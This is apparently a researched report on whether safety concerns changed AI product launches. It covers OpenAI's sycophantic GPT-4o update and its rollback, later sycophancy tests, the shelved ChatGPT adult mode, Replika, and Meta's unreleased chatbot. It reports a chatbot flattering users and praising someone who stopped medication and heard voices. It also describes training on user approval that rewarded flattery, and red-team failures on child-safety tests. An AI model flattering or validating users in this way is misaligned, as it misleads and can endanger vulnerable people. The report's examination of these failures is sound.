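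Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, people who worked on it told the Journal. Engineers kept using them because GPT-4o was so popular. This warning was about a training method and not a particular launch, so it was not a release objection, but it did identify the cause of the later trouble. (The sources are anonymous and were speaking after the event.)

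The system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" (Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025)). A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said was the original prompt, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" (Fortune (2025)). But the prompt is unlikely to be the main explanation, because OpenAI changed it first and still had to withdraw the model.

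### What the review found

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. Engineers made many versions of it, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests with some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success for the product team.

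HH also did well in most of the offline evaluations, but none of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, and OpenAI already had a rule against flattering people in its Model Spec. OpenAI also had researchers studying how models mirror their users and how users come to depend on them emotionally, but it had not made that work part of its launch process.

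The remaining test was a "vibe check" by the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off. One member told the Times that HH validated users in exaggerated terms and did too much to keep conversations going.

By OpenAI's account, the company then considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch it because the users who had tried the model liked it.

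The testers raised their doubts before the release, and the people deciding knew about them. OpenAI has confirmed both facts, which is rare, and they meet the first two conditions for saying that a concern changed a launch. The third condition was not met because OpenAI released the update as planned. Neither OpenAI nor the Times identified who made the final decision, and Georgetown Law listed that as an open question in July 2025.

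Neither of them reported that a tester asked OpenAI to delay or cancel the launch. A tester can say that a model feels wrong and still expect the company to release it. The team's verdict is best described as a negative review that managers could have treated as a reason to wait.

### How clearly did the testers warn?

The two main accounts differ on whether staff had raised sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the Times dates to before the launch.

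In OpenAI's version, managers had little more than a feeling among testers to act on. But if the employees are right, the testers had already identified the fault that made OpenAI withdraw the model four days later, a fault the Model Spec explicitly prohibited.

Both accounts may be accurate. If testers raised sycophancy in an informal Slack channel but not on the official form, OpenAI could truthfully say that nobody had flagged it "as part of" the testing. The testers might also have complained about excessive validation without calling it sycophancy, and an employee could have supplied the word when talking to a reporter months later. The channel's creation date and first messages would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

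The employees' version is somewhat more convincing. Three people described the channel, and a team member gave specific complaints that match what users noticed immediately. OpenAI also acknowledged in the same post that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so its experts knew what to look for. OpenAI's account is credible on most points because it embarrassed the company, but calling the warning vague makes the decision to release the update look better.

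### Why an A/B test can miss the harm

Users in the A/B test liked HH, and there is no reason to doubt that result. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it by measuring user approval. A model that has learned to please people will usually do well on such a test, whether through better answers or flattery.

Averages also hide rare harms. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that a chatbot's old version has this rate, that a new version doubles it to 0.14 percent, and that 100,000 people use each version and leave one rating each. If 80 percent of the old version's ratings are thumbs-up, and the 70 additional people with symptoms all switch from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the thumbs-up share falls only to 79.93 percent.

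| Illustration | Old version | New version | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | about 70 | about 140 | about 4.8 |
| Ratings that are thumbs-up | 80.00% | 79.93% | about 0.4 |

A standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For the difference between two small counts, it is roughly the square root of their sum, here √210, or about 14.5. The new version has 70 more people with symptoms, a difference of 4.8 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The ratings fall by 0.07 percentage points, but chance typically moves them by about 0.18 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

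Even this assumes that harmed users complain. A user whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a prophet may well give it a thumbs-up and may come back every day, which would make the new version look even better.

OpenAI would notice the harm only if someone measured it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the spring of 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

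A larger sample would also help. With 10,000 users for each version, the same doubling would be an increase from about 7 people to 14. That is a difference of 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If a delusion takes weeks to develop, a test lasting a few days will miss it however many users it includes.

The 0.07 percent figure comes from conversations that took place after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT. The doubling is an invented figure. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people HH harmed, if any.

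OpenAI had some evidence that frequent use was not always a good sign. In the autumn of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it was a reason to be careful about treating people's daily use of ChatGPT as proof that they were better off.

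### From HH back to GG

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Altman announced that day that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to TechYes' copy of a report by The Verge, an X user replied within ten minutes that the model had been acting like a yes-man, and Altman soon agreed that "it glazes too much", meaning it flattered people.

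More examples followed over the weekend. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Other replies were more worrying. The chatbot told a user who described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth".

OpenAI was monitoring complaints and early usage data, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that free users had the earlier version and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day (Fortune).

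OpenAI reversed this launch after release because of the public reaction and early data. The testers' earlier doubts may have helped OpenAI recognise the problem faster, but there is no evidence of that. On Monday the ChatGPT teams were still meeting in an improvised war room to work out what had gone wrong. They concluded that, in training, they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

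OpenAI restored GG, the version it had released in late March. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, described this version as "more balanced". But Altman had written on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the Times reported that these included GG. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a licensed copy of a Wall Street Journal article, also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

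So the rollback probably made the flattery less extreme without ending it. The thumbs signal is also less convincing as a complete explanation, because OpenAI described it as an April addition and GG was already too flattering in March. That month, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders received many odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this had put the new behaviour "on our radar". These emails from outside the company pointed to the same problem as the testers' complaints.

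### Was it a reasonable decision?

There is a fair case for OpenAI's decision. If the testers said only that the model felt slightly off, managers had no defined fault to fix and no obvious way to tell when they had fixed it. They also had favourable evidence from test scores and the behaviour of real users. A company that frequently updates a product can't halt a release every time an experienced employee dislikes the new tone, and testers presumably have misgivings about some updates that turn out fine. OpenAI could also undo the release, and it did so quickly.

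Hindsight can also make the testers seem more reliable than they are, because people remember this vibe check for being right. OpenAI has not published how often the same team doubted models that then caused no trouble, so we cannot tell how much weight such judgements deserve.

But rather than launch or reject HH right away, OpenAI could have held the update for a week, asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and run a few hundred similar prompts through HH and the previous version. Work on sycophancy tests was already under way. Neither OpenAI's post nor the Times mentions a deadline that ruled this out, and delaying an incremental update by a week would probably have done little harm. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short-lived mistake could affect many of them.

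Managers also trusted the favourable data too much. They knew that training now gave more weight to user approval, and some colleagues had warned about this change. They should therefore have expected approval to rise whether or not the model had improved. OpenAI later acknowledged that its testers had been picking up on a problem that its other measurements had missed. Releasing HH was defensible if the warning was as vague as OpenAI says, but the failure to follow it up with a simple test is much harder to defend.

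### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI made a series of promises in its two posts. The main ones were:

- to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as launch-blocking, on the strength of indirect measurements or qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
- to give expert testers' judgements more weight in the final decision;
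- to add tests of sycophancy to the launch process, and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- to let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase;
- to change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
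- to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

Outsiders could not check most of this at first. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for an independent party to verify them.

The promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to check, and OpenAI kept it for its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes a sycophancy score that the company used both to test the model and as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI also counted sycophantic answers directly in early A/B tests, which was a much better use of such tests than asking whether people liked the answers. With GPT-5, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and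 75 percent less common among paying users.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it measured flattery but again released a model without measuring related behaviour it already knew to be a problem. It had no launch tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or for conversations with people showing signs of delusion or mania. It created these tests later and ran them on the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 50.7 percent of that version's answers were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27.3 percent on mental health. An update on 3 October raised these scores to 97.6 and 92.6 percent. The low scores exaggerate how badly the August model usually behaved, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly.

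In November 2025 OpenAI made both tests part of its safety review before launches. It released GPT-5.1 Instant that month even though the model did somewhat worse than the October version of GPT-5. Scores fell from 94.4 to 88.3 percent on mental health and from 98.6 to 94.5 percent on emotional reliance, according to a table of OpenAI's results reproduced by OwnYourAI. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes* that the new model was still far better than the August one.

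In March 2026, before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced a harder test in which a simulated user talks with the model at length and adapts to its replies. The test can find problems that emerge only late in a conversation. OpenAI reported that its offline results differed from its trials with real users, where it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It launched the model and said it would keep monitoring.

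The same thing happened more clearly that August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a new default version of ChatGPT, reports a statistically significant drop in acceptable answers in the simulated self-harm conversations, from 96.7 percent for the version it replaced to 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unacceptable answers were therefore about three times as common in this test. OpenAI released the model because it had not seen an increase in such answers during trials with real users. It said it would investigate why the two results differed.

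This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to block a launch on indirect measurements even when A/B tests looked good. Here it went ahead with the launch after an indirect measurement looked bad and an online trial looked good. OpenAI does have good arguments on its side. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on the ordinary self-harm test, and it still beat the versions released before June on the simulated conversations. OpenAI also counted harmful answers in its online trial this time, not just ratings. But it did not publish the trial's size in the card, and a small trial can easily miss an increase in something rare.

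There is no public example of OpenAI holding back a ChatGPT update because expert testers disliked how it behaved. It may have happened privately, because the company makes many versions of each update and outsiders would not hear about one that testers persuaded it to discard. The central promise therefore remains unconfirmed, and the August 2026 launch suggests that good results from real users can still outweigh a bad result elsewhere.

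OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also applies the word "blocking" to behaviour, but in a different setting. It describes blocking alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. OpenAI introduced these in response to Astra's hacking ability and an earlier security incident. They deal mainly with models that break security rules or exceed their authority, which has little to do with a chatbot's personality.

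OpenAI has done better on communication. The August 2026 card accompanied an update to a model that the company had already released, and it reports where the new version did worse. In April 2025 the company did not publish a proper explanation of what had changed. Users can also now choose from several personalities and adjust ChatGPT's warmth. There is little public evidence on the alpha phase or on how much weight testers' judgements now carry.

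Current models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (September 2026), a benchmark, ran eight of them through 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent of the conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4 percent. Across the models, 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply, which helps explain why single-question tests miss the problem. A prompt telling Astra to put accuracy first reduced its failure rate to 3.1 percent, but in conversations where the user deserved some validation, the same prompt raised it from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. A company that suppresses flattery too bluntly gets a cold or preachy chatbot, which OpenAI's customers had already complained about.

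### Code Orange and the end of GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more people and resources to the problem. In October it declared another, over growth. Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Platformer reported the same target and wrote that usage had levelled off since the summer.

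Setting a growth target does not break any of the promises OpenAI made in May. OpenAI can also gain users by improving the product, and that same month it released the update that greatly improved ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. But daily use was one of the measures on which HH had done so well, and managers who must raise it have a reason to discount a tester who thinks a popular model is too agreeable.

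In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). These signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who had worked on the model said their effect on usage was "like a 'wow' bump". Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects, and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback could not become too powerful. The article also reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release that month, but it did not report that their concern was safety.

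OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o itself with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested at losing a model they considered a friend that the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. In October, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would retire the model, and did so on 13 February.

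OpenAI's public reason for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. Lawyers suing OpenAI credited their lawsuits. Any of these reasons could have been enough, and nobody has reported that the testers who had doubted HH played a part. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

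## Which products were dropped after people inside objected?

In March 2026 OpenAI shelved a feature that would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Some of its employees had objected, as had all eight members of a council it had set up to advise it on well-being. This is the best-known case of an AI company dropping a product that its own people had called harmful, but investors' concerns, technical problems and a new strategy may also have contributed. There is less evidence about Replika, a companion app that stopped using OpenAI's models after a staff debate in 2020, and about a chatbot that Meta tested in 2025 but did not release.

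### The promise of an adult mode

Altman announced the feature, soon known as "adult mode", on X on 14 October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, he promised "erotica for verified adults" from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. He said the company had been careful because of concerns about unhealthy attachments to AI, but could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Critics included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to R-rated films (Fortune, 2025).

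The announcement surprised Altman's staff, whom he had not warned, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some were frustrated because OpenAI had introduced its new advisory council only hours earlier. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members' role was to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy uses of AI. OpenAI had already promised the product, with a date, when it told the New York Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being.

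OpenAI already knew that some people were attached to ChatGPT. The same 2025 analysis that looked for signs of psychosis and mania found that 0.15 percent of users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found GPT-5 much better than the previous model in simulated mental health crises, but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Neither finding was about erotica, so OpenAI had good reason to study the question before promising the feature.

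### Two delays and a unanimous council

In December an OpenAI executive said that adult mode would come in the first quarter of 2026 instead. The company needed a way to tell adults from minors, and in January it began rolling out a tool that predicts users' ages. The age check may well explain this first delay.

OpenAI briefed the council on its plans that month, and all eight members opposed the feature. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council could only advise, though The Decoder calls this a vote. OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

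The council's members are outside experts, not safety staff, but employees had similar worries. Some warned of compulsive use, conversations that drifted toward increasingly extreme content, and users giving up real relationships. Others doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, the Financial Times reported. Better testing would not have resolved all of these objections.

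In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. OpenAI still wanted to release the feature, but said that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Decoder reports that the company also mentioned internal concerns and technical challenges, but neither is in the statement Engadget quotes.

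In mid-March, OpenAI still hoped to launch in a month or so, according to Futurism, which cited the Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* said ChatGPT would write erotic text but would not produce explicit images, audio or video. It is unclear whether OpenAI had removed anything from the original plan to satisfy critics, since Altman had promised only "erotica" in October. A text-only version would not have addressed the council's main objection, because people can become dependent on a chatbot that only writes.

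Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company confirmed it. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

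### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was one of the employees who opposed adult mode. She oversaw the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour and their enforcement, so she belonged to the safety staff. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firing a month later, citing anonymous sources who said she had criticised the feature before her dismissal.

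OpenAI's stated reason for firing Beiermeister was that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI also denied that her departure was related to objections she had raised, TechRadar reported.

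It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. The order of events could be the same whether OpenAI wanted to get rid of a critic or fired her for the reason it gave, though TechRadar called the timing "difficult to ignore". To tell which happened, an outsider would need the complaint against her, the findings of any investigation, and a record of when the managers who dismissed her learned that she opposed the feature. A headline such as Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* is accurate, but readers can easily take "who opposed" to mean "because she opposed".

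Whatever the reason, her dismissal removed a senior opponent of adult mode almost three months before OpenAI shelved the feature. She may have persuaded colleagues who stayed, but the accounts of the March decision do not credit her.

### Why OpenAI gave up adult mode

News reports mention at least seven possible causes. OpenAI itself gave only some of them.

| Possible cause | Did OpenAI give it as a reason? |
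|---|---|
| Other products mattered more | Yes, in early March and again in late March |
| Too little research on the effects | Yes, in late March |
| Technical problems | In early March, according to The Decoder |
| Concerns inside the company | In early March, according to The Decoder |
| The council's opposition | Not in its reported statements |
| Investors' doubts | Not in its reported statements |
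| Errors in the age check | No, it said the system met industry standards |

The employees' objections were serious enough that OpenAI debated scrapping the feature, which it later did. An unnamed former senior employee told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Business Today (2026) wrote that the issue had contributed to this person's departure. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported from the same interview that the employee left "over the issue", a stronger claim that is less safe to rely on.

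OpenAI knew of the council's opposition in January but kept working toward a launch for two more months, so the opposition was not enough by itself. It may have mattered more once it became public and embarrassed the company. The Journal published the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in mid-March, when OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths, and the company shelved the feature days later.

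Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggested that this may have been the decisive objection. The motive is plausible because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps by the end of the year, and the risks of sexual content had just become clear when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. However, the sources said only that investors had questioned the plan, not that they had demanded its cancellation.

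The age check was a more practical obstacle. At one point it misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would have misclassified about 12 million of them. Far fewer would have looked for erotica, and it is unclear whether the age prediction alone would have given them access. The Next Web says OpenAI relied on it instead of strict identity checks, while Business Today says users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18. OpenAI replied that no such system is foolproof, which is true but supports the council's warning that minors would get through.

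(The Next Web describes the error as roughly one in ten of all users. That is a different measure, because it would include adults whom the system took for minors, and they would have suffered nothing worse than annoyance.)

Engineers also struggled to build the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and now needed them to write some of it while still refusing the rest. When engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. This problem explains a delay better than it explains shelving the product indefinitely, since engineers could have kept working on the filters.

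OpenAI's shift to work tools, such as coding assistants, best explains why it gave up adult mode when it did. The company wanted to drop what it called "side quests", and in the same week it announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. Disney's plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal involving Sora also collapsed. If OpenAI was willing to give up Sora and Disney's investment to focus on work tools, it probably needed little persuading to give up adult mode.

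But a change of strategy does not explain why OpenAI said it needed research on emotional attachment. That reason closely matches the objections of the council and the employees. It also makes the company look good, so it will be stronger evidence if OpenAI publishes the research.

The case meets three of the four conditions for saying that a concern changed a launch. Staff and advisers objected before OpenAI changed its mind, the company knew about the objections, and it abandoned a plan that had a public date. The case does not meet the fourth condition, because other causes explain the change at least as well. Most likely, the new strategy determined the timing, while the objections and the technical problems made adult mode easy to drop. OpenAI might have finished the feature a few months later if no one had objected, and it might have launched in April if the strategy had not changed.

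Some of these causes also overlap. The council predicted that minors would get access, and the age check's errors would have let them in. OpenAI would have measured the error rate without a council, so if the age check stopped the launch, the advisers had little effect on the decision even though they were right.

OpenAI has called the feature "on hold", so it may be delayed rather than dropped. In September 2026 it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column.

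### Replika and the ban on adult content

OpenAI's staff had argued about much the same thing in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The company was then selling developers access to its language model. One customer was Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend. Many users fell in love with their companions, and sexually charged exchanges were common, according to Artem Rodichev, who was Replika's head of AI.

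Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. Users showed signs of dependence when the app started to charge for erotic messages. Steven Adler, then at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, was alarmed that vulnerable people were relying on a model that OpenAI had never trained to provide therapy. She tested how it answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others then argued in memos and on Slack that letting Replika use the technology was risky. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they wanted, the same principle Altman used to justify adult mode five years later.

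OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose article is the main source for the debate, report both events after the warnings from Krueger's side, but do not say that the warnings caused either one. They also do not report who ended the relationship. Replika could have left for its own reasons, such as price or wanting to use its own models.

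The ban is easier to connect to the debate than the parting, because OpenAI alone wrote its usage policy. But the ban addresses only some of the warnings. It would have covered the paid erotic messages that had exposed users' dependence, but it would not have stopped a companion app from encouraging dependence without sexual content or corrected the model's answers about eating disorders. If Krueger's tests had been the main reason for the ban, it would probably mention mental health.

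Krueger and her colleagues raised their concerns early, and OpenAI's policy moved in the direction they wanted. A 2021 memo explaining the new rule could show whether the people who wrote the rule had read hers. Even if she and her colleagues did influence it, their success would have been limited, because OpenAI could decide only whether its own models powered such an app. Krueger told the New York Times that some of the later harm to chatbot users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

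### The chatbot Meta did not release

Meta's case became public through a lawsuit that New Mexico filed in December 2023. The state alleged that the company's design choices and deceptive statements had exposed children to harms including sexual exploitation. After a two-phase trial, the state won a $942 million judgment, according to the New Mexico Legislature's briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

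The evidence in the case included Meta's own tests of a chatbot, which Axios reported in February 2026 in *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found*. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in the case, had cited tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67 percent of the time. His university confirmed this in NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

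*Unsealed Court Documents Expose Critical Vulnerabilities in Meta's AI Development* gives more detail, but it is an article on an AI news site and a much weaker source than Axios. It dates Meta's internal report to 6 June 2025. The chatbot failed 66.8 percent of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent on sex crimes, violent crimes and hate speech, and 54.8 percent on suicide and self-harm. McCoy testified that this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to".

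Red teamers were trying to make the chatbot misbehave, so these figures do not mean that two thirds of ordinary conversations would have gone wrong. They are still very bad, because a determined teenager or predator would also try more than once, and a chatbot that fails on two out of three attempts will usually fail within a few tries.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, answered on X that "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product". He said this was why Meta tested products. If he is right, Meta's testers had more influence than the people who objected to adult mode, because the testers' findings alone were enough to stop the launch. The testers would not have needed to ask for anything, since managers could read the failure rates and decide.

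Stone's explanation made Meta look good, and he gave it about eight months after the tests, in response to bad publicity. By contrast, OpenAI itself announced in September 2026 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). But the test results, which came out in court, support Stone's account because they are bad enough to explain the decision.

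The evidence is weakest for Meta's earlier plan. The article with the detailed figures does not name the product, and its suggestion that Meta meant it for AI Studio, the company's service for building custom AI characters, is a guess. Without a name or a planned launch date, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta cancelled a product that was nearly ready or stopped work on an early prototype. They also cannot rule out that engineers fixed the chatbot and Meta released it later under another name. In that case the tests would have delayed and improved the product rather than stopped it. An internal message from the summer of 2025 that cancelled the launch and cited the failure rates would settle most of this.

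Meanwhile, Meta had let users build other chatbots, called AI characters, in AI Studio since July 2024. In January 2026, after criticism of these characters, Meta paused teenagers' access to some of them. The characters' failure rates on the same tests before launch would be the best check on Stone's claim that Meta withholds products when its testers find serious problems.

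## Were the delays announced between 2019 and 2025 caused by safety staff?

Meta pointed to its unreleased chatbot as proof that its testing works. OpenAI and Anthropic cite models they delayed: GPT-2 in 2019, an early version of Claude in 2022, GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and a model that OpenAI let anyone download in 2025. No public source shows safety staff asking for one of these delays and managers agreeing. But policy staff helped write the decision to withhold GPT-2, and testers' findings led to changes in GPT-4 before its launch.

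Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, an outside evaluator advised against deploying an early version. Anthropic changed the model but has not said that this delayed the launch.

| Model | Time held back | What differed at launch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nearly nine months | Nothing in the model itself; OpenAI added a detector and documentation | Only time passed |
| Early Claude | Up to about a year | Unknown | Too little evidence |
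| GPT-4 | About seven months | It refused requests that the early version had answered | Product changed |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | About three weeks, after an earlier delay | Better tests, but no known change to the model | Only time passed |
| Claude Opus 4 | No known delay | It obeyed harmful instructions less readily | Product changed |

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic, which was new at the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a much smaller version instead.

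The size of such a model is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version with 117 million parameters in February, one with 345 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its later posts put the two smallest at 124 and 355 million.)

OpenAI first described this as a staged release in May. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By November OpenAI was calling it "our original staged release plan".

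OpenAI used the time for research, working with four outside institutions and speaking with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model that wrote propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI said in August that a practical detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but the one it released in November caught about 95 percent of the full model's output.

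Most of these findings were reasons for caution, but OpenAI still released the full model. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and Cornell's readers had found the full model only slightly more credible than the one already available, with scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10 (OpenAI). The second argument has a weakness, because if a company releases a model in small enough steps, each step will look harmless compared with the last, however much the model changes overall. The gap was larger between the full model and the 355-million-parameter version, which had scored 6.07.

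By then other organisations had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer prevented much. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give others a test case of a full staged release, so the last few months of the delay served partly to demonstrate the method. The method also depends on keeping the larger versions secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

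Safety staff had a clearer part in this decision than in any of the later delays. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, co-wrote the February post with five others, and Brundage was listed as first author on the May update. OpenAI described the decision in the post as a departure from its "traditional publishing", so it was changing an established practice, though not cancelling a launch date. But nobody has reported that the policy staff had to overcome opposition. They seem to have helped make the decision with the researchers who built GPT-2, rather than persuading reluctant managers.

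### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt and fear-mongering, VentureBeat reported that February. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that journalists would write more about a model if its makers called it dangerous, and that the coverage would raise the perceived value of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI clearly wanted coverage, since it had given reporters access to GPT-2.

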